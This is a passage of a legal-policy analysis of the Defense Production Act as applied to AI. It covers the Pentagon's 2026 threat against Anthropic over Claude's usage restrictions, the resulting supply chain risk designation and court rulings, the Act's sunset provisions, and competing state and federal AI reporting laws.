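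Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the DPA, treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

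Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no one who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

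The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, but it still expected Anthropic to keep working for the Pentagon during a phase-out of up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. In their posts, neither man named a law that would require this help. If Anthropic's contracts did not require it, Title I of the DPA would have been the obvious law to use.

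### What Title I adds to section 705

A company that receives a demand under section 705 has to give the government information, but it can go on selling the same products to the same customers on the same terms. Under Title I, officials can decide which customers a company serves first, make it accept a contract it does not want, and control who gets its products. The maximum criminal penalty is the same for defying either power.

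Hegseth is not known to have said which part of the Act he meant, but Rozenshtein infers that it was Title I and calls this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII.

The two powers also have different legal tests. Information demanded under Section 705 must help to enforce or administer the Act, and the case for the AI reports was weakest on this point. A Title I order must be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and an order to supply the armed forces meets that test easily. Mehra and other critics of the reports argued that Congress wrote the Act to obtain goods and services for defense, which is what Hegseth wanted to do. His threat therefore fit the Act's purpose much better than a demand for test results on biological weapons, although carrying it out would have been far harsher on the company.

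### Three possible orders

Even if Hegseth had met the purpose test, the limits of what he could order would have remained unclear. Rozenshtein asks whether the Act lets the government compel a company to supply something it does not already make, and whether a given demand amounts to that. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the broad view that the Act does allow such compulsion. Baker reads the text more narrowly and argues that Congress would have clearly stated such a duty if it had meant to impose one. The major questions doctrine would also support the narrow reading.

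The mildest order would give the Pentagon priority access to the existing product. When demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, the company would have to process military requests before those of other customers. The government often uses this power, including for software, and such an order would almost certainly be lawful. It would have been useless in this dispute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and objected only to the terms.

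An order to supply the same model without the usage restrictions was closest to what Hegseth demanded, and its legality is the hardest to judge. The government could argue that the product would not change. The facts later established in court support this, since the two prohibitions existed only as written terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. It could add that the restrictions reflected what the model could do safely. In a January email, Amodei attributed them to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On this argument, Anthropic's refusal concerned safety as well as contract terms, like a manufacturer's refusal to sell a valve for use in aircraft because it has never tested the valve in flight.

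If the government had relied on its power to give orders priority, Anthropic might have been able to refuse under a Commerce Department regulation. The regulation lets companies reject a priority order when the buyer is unwilling to meet their "regularly established terms of sale or payment", as Hegseth was. But it also lets Commerce direct otherwise, so another Cabinet department could have removed that ground for refusal.

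The power to allocate services looks more promising for the government, because the President may do so "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. A court could read "conditions" to include removing a supplier's usage limits. But past practice offers little support for that reading. The government rationed metals during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic, and those orders determined who received a product, not whether the recipient could ignore the maker's restrictions on its use. Rozenshtein reports Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

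The government's case is weakest if it demands a retrained model. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests even when a contract permits them, and the Pentagon might have wanted that behavior removed. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Evidence in the later lawsuit strengthens this view, because Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, but a court would probably not accept such a large power based only on a definition.

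Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it had deliberately chosen not to build.

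An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would also raise a more serious First Amendment question than the reporting requirement did. The reporting requirement made companies disclose facts, but if training decisions are like an editor's choices, the retraining order would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several Justices doubted how far that principle goes.

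Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, even if he was unsure of winning these arguments. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Commerce Secretary Raimondo's 2021 warning to chip companies seems to have worked this way, but Hegseth's warning did not change Anthropic's behavior.

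### The supply chain designation in court

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes that let the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no other American company that had received such a designation.

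Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because different courts review decisions under the two statutes. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
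| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Present effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

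The abandoned DPA threat counted against the government in California. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a DPA order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with the government's claim three days later that the company was a danger. She also cited a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which senior Pentagon official Emil Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process and misapplied the statute. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

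The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. After the company produced undisputed evidence that it could not do this, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion. It concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court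 found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

If the risk lies in Claude's training, deleting two sentences from a contract would not have removed it. The Pentagon would have needed a retrained model, and of the three possible DPA orders, an order to retrain has the weakest support in the Act.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted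 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether the DPA could have applied to Claude, and the option of using it remained open for months afterwards. Lin's preliminary injunction in March left the Pentagon free to take any lawful action available to it on February 27, which would have included any valid DPA order.

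If the Washington ruling stands, the government will also have less need to threaten companies with the DPA. It can pressure a company that wants defense business by excluding it from that business, without having to defend a novel reading of Title I. But exclusion cannot get the military a product that the company refuses to supply, so officials who needed a particular model would still have a reason to use the Act.

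### Objections to the threat and defenses of the Pentagon

The day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim publicly opposed using the DPA. Warren said Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources for national security, not to provide "tools to extort American companies". The senators warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong DPA and weaken the United States in its competition with China. They were responding to reports that he would use the Act to blacklist Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Those reports confused his two threats, because blacklisting would come from procurement law, not the DPA.

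The objection to the purpose of such an order is weaker than it sounds, since ordering a company to supply the military is a very traditional use of the Act. The objection to how the Act would be used is stronger, because Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and the day after the designation OpenAI announced a contract to provide its models for classified work. Title I does not require the government to show that nobody else can do the job. But if other suppliers could, a DPA order would look less like a way to meet a military need than a way to win a dispute with one company.

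The Pentagon's defenders focus on control of military decisions. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

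Endrias and Rozenshtein, who criticize the designation, accept that a vendor able to restrict uses in the middle of military operations could be a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Michael claimed that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

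These arguments justify buying from another company, but they are much weaker support for a DPA order. Thayer says that a company may "decline" the government's business, and a Title I order would take away that choice. Compulsion would also leave the military dependent on an unwilling supplier, which is a poor way to address the fear that the supplier is unreliable.

### Did reporting lead to the threat?

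The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The Pentagon knew Claude as a customer, and the reporting program had been defunct for more than a year. The dispute therefore did not fit the simplest version of the critics' fear, that officials would read alarming reports and then want power over the companies. The aims were also nearly opposite, since the reports were meant to reveal dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up some of its safeguards.

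A subtler version of the argument is that later officials could use the 2023 AI order as a precedent, since it made it harder to deny that the Act reaches AI. This probably helped little in Anthropic's case. The company already had a military agreement, and the government had long placed priority orders for software, so a court would not have needed Biden's order to see the connection with national defense. The precedent would matter more against a developer with no defense business, where the government could reuse BIS's argument that the country's defense will come to depend on large AI models in general.

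The order did not help answer the questions that would have decided the dispute. Section 705 does not address whether a company must sell without its usual restrictions or build something new. Developers answered a questionnaire, but that does not show whether the government can make them retrain a model.

Using the Act to require reports did not make officials more comfortable with using it to issue orders. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had attacked Biden's much milder use of the Act as "overreach". The administration that threatened Anthropic had itself ended the reports.

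The critics are right, however, about how the Act is designed. Surveys under section 705 help officials decide how to use the other titles, and BIS defended its AI rule partly on that ground. A quarterly list of large computing clusters would have shown officials where to find capacity if they wanted to allocate it. A future administration could use such reports to prepare a Title I order, even if this one did not.

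Withdrawing the 2023 AI order did not address the source of that risk. Hegseth's threat rested on Title I, which Congress wrote in 1950 and which he could have invoked even if no AI company had ever filed a report. Kimbrell and Czerniawski, who in 2023 asked Congress to tighten the Act's definitions or let it lapse, were closer to right than critics who only wanted the order repealed.

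## How long such a requirement lasts and what a statute would add

President Trump ended the AI reporting requirement with one line in a list of revocations. He could do so because it depended on an earlier president's order, which a president can revoke at will. A requirement under the DPA can also lapse, because most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. As of the first week of December 2026, that date was December 11.

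A final regulation would have been harder to undo than the 2023 AI order. If BIS had finalized its quarterly reporting rule before Trump took office, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule. The new administration would have had to propose a repeal, take comments for at least 30 days and answer them. Officials could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime, but companies would still have had a legal duty to report.

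Finishing the rule quickly would also have exposed it to cancellation under the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities if the President signs, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. A new Congress gets another chance to cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration. BIS proposed the AI rule in September 2024, so any final version would have been open to this. Cancellation would have prevented BIS from trying again under the DPA, an option the revocation left open.

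### An Act that keeps expiring

Section 705, the information power in Title VII, expires on the date set by the sunset clause in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. The clause ends Titles I, III and VII except for four sections, which limit wage and price controls, protect companies that obey a regulation a court later finds invalid, allow voluntary agreements between companies, and provide for the review of foreign takeovers.

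Congress often misses the Defense Production Act's expiration date. According to the Code's amendment notes, 15 of the 20 laws that have moved the date since 1986 became law after the old date had passed. Many of the gaps lasted only a few days, and temporary funding laws may have covered some others. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least two real lapses in the past 40 years.

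The Act first lapsed on October 20, 1990, during the buildup to the Gulf War, after Congress had extended it by a few days or weeks at a time. Congress did not renew it until August 17, 1991, after the war had ended. If quarterly AI reporting had existed then, three filing dates would have fallen in the gap.

Congress backdated that renewal to the day the Act had expired, and did the same with the next two. Backdating can restore the legal basis for regulations and contracts, but the Constitution bars Congress from retroactively making a legal act a crime. A developer that ignored a new demand during a lapse could therefore argue that nobody could prosecute it later.

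The second lapse ran from October into November 2025. Under the proposed AI rule, companies' notifications would have been due on October 15, during that lapse. In December 2025, Congress set a new end date of September 30, 2026, in the annual defense policy act.

The next extension came in a bill that began as a renewal of trade preferences for African countries. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed it on September 2, and describes it as a temporary funding law that also extends highway and veterans' programs. Section 2004 of the text in the Congressional Record for September 1 extends the DPA by replacing "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in its sunset clause. The wording matches the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August 2. This time Congress acted four weeks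 before the deadline, but it extended the DPA by only ten weeks.

Congress had passed no further extension by the first days of December. The White House has asked for temporary funding through March 31, 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expects an extension into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. But lawmakers still have no agreed plan, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and some Democrats want to withhold their votes unless the bill restricts funding for the Iran war.

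The next funding bill will extend the DPA only if it includes a clause that does so. The September law continued agency budgets in one part and moved the DPA's expiration date in another. Congress will probably include such a clause again, since the Act has bipartisan support. Even so, a company deciding how seriously to take a standing reporting duty would notice that the duty's legal basis depended on a dispute over a war budget.

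A new statute could also expire. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 specifically to help companies share information about cyberattacks, but it has an end date, which the September law also moved to December 11. The 1970 law behind bank reports on large cash transactions is a better model. It has no general expiry date, and banks have filed the reports for half a century.

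### The two-year clause

The Defense Production Act appears to give two different end dates for section 705. According to the U.S. Code, the President may use the section "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", but the sunset clause ends it on the same day as most of Title VII. If the Act lapses on December 11, 2026, either BIS can still send compulsory surveys until December 2028 or it loses that power the same day, depending on which provision controls.

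The government would have a respectable argument that section 705 lasts two years beyond the Act's expiry. Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the two-year phrase would have none if section 705 always ended with the Act. Section 706 supports the same reading, because it provides that the end of any authority under the Act does not defeat a suit or prosecution over earlier events. That provision can matter only after an expiry, yet section 706 is also missing from the list of sections that survive, so Congress must have expected parts of Title VII to keep working for a while.

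A company could answer that the list of sections that outlast the Act is complete. A 2003 law added a section to that list and a sentence on industry studies to section 705, but it did not add section 705 to the list. When Congress rewrote the clause in 2009, it left section 705 out again.

The phrase "in effect" is harder to interpret. Four sections of the Act never expire, so part of the chapter is always in effect. On a literal reading, the two years that follow the chapter's expiration might never begin, and the information power would be permanent. That reading is hard to reconcile with the sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date.

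The most likely explanation is that Congress gave officials two years to finish work left over from price and production controls. The phrase seems to go back to 1950, when officials expected to enforce such controls for a limited time. An inspector might need a seller's books for 1952 well after the controls had ended.

This reading would let BIS pursue a company that ignored a survey before the lapse, and probably one that had received a survey but not yet answered it. It would give BIS little basis for a new AI survey, because the answers must help to enforce or administer the Act. Once Titles I and III have lapsed, little remains to administer except foreign takeover reviews and voluntary agreements. No leading case seems to settle the question.

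The problem may soon arise in practice. BIS sent its survey to about 500 companies in 3D printing in November 2026, and if it allowed the usual 30 to 60 days, many answers will be due after December 11. Most recipients would be wise to answer anyway, because the questionnaire takes little work and Congress usually renews the Act. An AI developer might decide differently about a file on how it protects its model weights, since it could not take the file back if a court later ruled that the power had expired.

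### The House bill to renew the Act

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced on February 25, 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unless the bill becomes law before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

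The bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. That would avoid further short extensions for nearly five years and cover about 19 quarterly filing dates. But a new president will take office in January 2029 and could withdraw any AI reporting requirement more than two years before the Act expired.

It would also raise the maximum fine in section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to supply information and for leaking it. The general federal sentencing law already allows fines of up to $100,000 for individuals and $200,000 for organizations for crimes that carry up to a year in prison, unless the specific law exempts the offense, which section 705 does not. The increase would therefore mostly make the real penalty clear to someone who reads only the DPA.

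Another clause would bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which the bill defines as data whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Training plans and cluster locations contain little such information. Raw records of safety tests might contain more, if they identify the testers or include conversations with real users. BIS could still ask for summaries of the results, or for the anonymized tester profiles that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

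The bill's most interesting provisions for AI would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology under the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials from several agencies. These provisions do not mention reporting. The subcommittee would study how agencies and industry could use new technologies and how those technologies affect activities essential to national defense. It would choose its own list of technologies after considering six fields, including artificial intelligence.

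Critics of the 2023 AI order argued that BIS was not collecting the reports for any program under the Act. If Congress told a subcommittee to study AI and national defense, the subcommittee would have an obvious use for the reports, and a survey to inform its work would help fairly directly to administer the Act. The bill gives the subcommittee no power to demand answers, so BIS would still have to use section 705.

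The bill would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. This would strengthen the weakest part of the case for AI reporting, which concerns the results of tests on biological weapons. BIS could argue that officials preparing for a deliberate outbreak need to know whether a model makes one easier to cause. The government would no longer have to connect its questions to a particular title of the main disaster-relief law. Grabow, who already objects to the ever-wider definition of national defense, would presumably object to this addition too.

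The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the government to use its priority powers only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that officials have formally declared. The bill's text seems to narrow those powers less, because it attaches the emergency condition to the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order that made one company supply the Pentagon ahead of its other customers would not control general distribution, so it might not need an emergency.

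A smaller edit could matter more to AI companies. The President may now give orders priority when he deems it "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act on Anthropic while telling the company that he had many other suppliers. Those suppliers would have made such an order harder to justify as necessary than as appropriate.

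Even if a court applied the emergency condition to every Title I order, a president could often meet it. The condition covers any national emergency the President has declared, and the cyberattack emergency that the 2023 AI order invoked remained in effect after that order ended. Officials would still have to show that their order addressed that emergency.

### State laws and federal bills

While the federal requirement ended, states passed their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reported in November that New York had opened registration for developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

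By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

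| Measure | Who is covered | What and when | To whom | How officials can enforce it or act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed DPA rule, never in force | Developers and cluster owners above a computing threshold | Training plans, clusters, security and test results, every quarter | BIS, in confidence | Criminal penalties for willful refusal, no power over release |
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, serious incidents within 15 days | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, no power over release |
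| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and state officials | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, no power over release |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public and state officials | Independent auditors check compliance |
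| FRONTIER Act, bill | Frontier developers | Evaluations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Regulator could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Frontier developers | Evaluation before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers would need approval to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company, with most measures starting 18 months after passage | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Regulator could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some harms |

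The state laws do several things that BIS could not have done with confidence under section 705. They require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. They also require prompt reports of serious incidents. The proposed BIS rule did not, so a dangerous event just after a quarterly filing might have gone unreported for almost three months. California also protects employees who report dangers, as IAPS had wanted BIS to do on a voluntary basis.

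California's law is also clearer about what counts toward the threshold. It adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so it covers a developer that passes the threshold only when the stages are combined. It was arguable whether the BIS text covered such a developer.

BIS would have learned some things that state laws do not require companies to report. California's SB 53 does not require a company to announce a training run months ahead or cover cloud companies that own large clusters but develop no frontier model. The regular summaries the law requires, due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, cover catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models. Officials would still need the federal questions to learn who is about to train the next large model, and where.

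A company cannot disclose much in a public framework about how it guards its model weights, because thieves could read it. BIS would have received that information in confidence from any covered company in the country, and could have shared it with defense agencies.

State reports might limit what BIS can ask. Before using section 705, officials must be assured that adequate data are not available from "any Federal or other responsible agency". California's Office of Emergency Services could well be a responsible agency, and SB 53 allows the state to pass reports to the federal government. A developer could therefore tell BIS to get its incident reports from the state. BIS regulations let BIS ask the developer again if it cannot obtain the other agency's copy, so this would probably delay a survey rather than prevent it.

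### What a federal statute would add

A federal statute would mainly settle whether the government has the authority to require reports. The hardest disputes over AI reporting concerned whether collecting safety test results helps to administer a law about industrial capacity and whether an "industry study" can last indefinitely. If Congress explicitly required developers to report certain test results every quarter, both disputes would be resolved and the major questions doctrine would not apply. Constitutional limits would remain, so a law that required developers to publish opinions about political topics would face the same First Amendment problems no matter which legislature passed it.

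Congress could also require an agency to collect the reports, publish a yearly summary and brief congressional committees. Section 705 permits the President to collect information but does not require him to. Under such a statute, a president who disliked the program could still neglect it, but he could not end it by executive order, and Congress could ask why the reports had stopped.

The federal bills of late 2026 would go much further by letting officials use what they learn to block a model. A company that reports a worrying result to BIS risks bad publicity if the result leaks, while under the MONITOR Act the same result might keep its product off the market. The power to block models would make the information more useful, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to test less rigorously and describe the results favorably. This is one reason for the SAFE AI Act to put government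 evaluators inside the companies.

These bills are unlikely to become law soon. All three would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Akin notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, which may help the bills in Congress, but the President could still veto them.

The executive branch took smaller steps toward federal reporting. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. His June 2026 order invited developers to give the government early access to their models but requires nothing of those that decline. Neither step replaced the information that BIS had begun to collect in 2024.

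### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Officials could also use Section 708 of the DPA for AI safety. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to help provide for the national defense. Competitors who share sensitive information or agree on how to behave normally risk an antitrust lawsuit, but a company that keeps to the terms of an approved agreement can use it as a defense.

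Congress set limits on these agreements among companies. The official in charge must first find that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose with a less anticompetitive one or without any agreement. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep a record of them. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

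During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such agreements to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate and share information. In 2026, after nine months of preparation, Trump invoked the same power to let munitions makers work together on production problems, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

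AI developers could use an agreement of this kind to share test results on biological weapons, warn each other about attempts to steal model weights, or adopt common tests. Common tests would also let officials compare companies' results, which the 2024 survey did not allow. Federal officials would attend the discussions, so they would learn much of what BIS had wanted to know.

Section 708 is also one of the four sections exempt from the Act's sunset clause, so an agreement signed this year would still be valid if the DPA lapsed on December 11. The Act's definition of "national defense" is in a section that does expire, but a court would presumably keep using the old definition.

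Voluntary agreements under section 708 have considerable limits. They bind only the companies that join, and the developer that most worries officials may stay out. Section 708 also applies more clearly to an agreement to make more shells than to one to delay a model's release. An agreement to share safety tests would fit reasonably well as preparation against attack. An agreement to delay or limit the most capable models would suppress a product, and the Attorney General would have to find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve its purpose.

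### Keeping the DPA as a stopgap

The best argument for using the DPA in the meantime is speed. BIS sent its first AI survey less than three months after the 2023 AI order. It already has trained staff, a general approval for surveys, confidentiality rules and legal authority over companies in every state. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after passage, and the draft has not been introduced. If a developer plans a dangerous training run in 2027, section 705 is the only federal power that clearly lets officials ask about it beforehand.

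A survey would also improve the eventual statute. Legislators are now choosing thresholds, deadlines and definitions for companies whose internal practices they know mainly from public frameworks and voluntary disclosures. One set of confidential answers from every developer in scope would show which questions are clear, how long they take to answer and which answers officials can use.

The Act's sunset dates matter less to a survey than to a standing reporting duty. BIS can easily complete a survey with a 30-day deadline between two expiry dates, and can repeat it after each renewal if it still has a good reason. The quarterly rule needed the Act to stay in force without interruption, and the Act's history gave BIS little reason to expect that.

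On the other hand, Congress may feel less pressure to write a law if BIS appears to be watching the industry already. A new president can then stop the surveys and leave nothing in their place. That is roughly what happened in January 2025, though nobody can know whether Congress would have acted without the 2023 AI order. California enacted its own law in September 2025, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

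The stopgap also weakens developers' trust in the government. After Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, a developer that reports the location and size of its clusters may reasonably wonder whether officials will later use the report to decide whose computing power to commandeer. The DPA doesn't forbid that use, but Congress could do so in a separate reporting law.

A stopgap is easiest to justify as a narrow survey, sent at most once a year, about training plans, computing clusters and security. Those questions have good legal support, and the states are not asking most of them. The case for recreating the 2024 proposal is weak because its permanent schedule and its questions about weapons would invite a lawsuit, which a temporary measure should avoid.

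Congress also has a simpler option than creating a new regulator. It must pass a bill to extend the DPA each time the Act is due to expire, and that bill could settle the argument over authority by adding a sentence to section 705 that explicitly authorizes mandatory reports on advanced AI. The new sentence would expire with the rest of the section, though, unless Congress placed it among the provisions exempt from the sunset clause.
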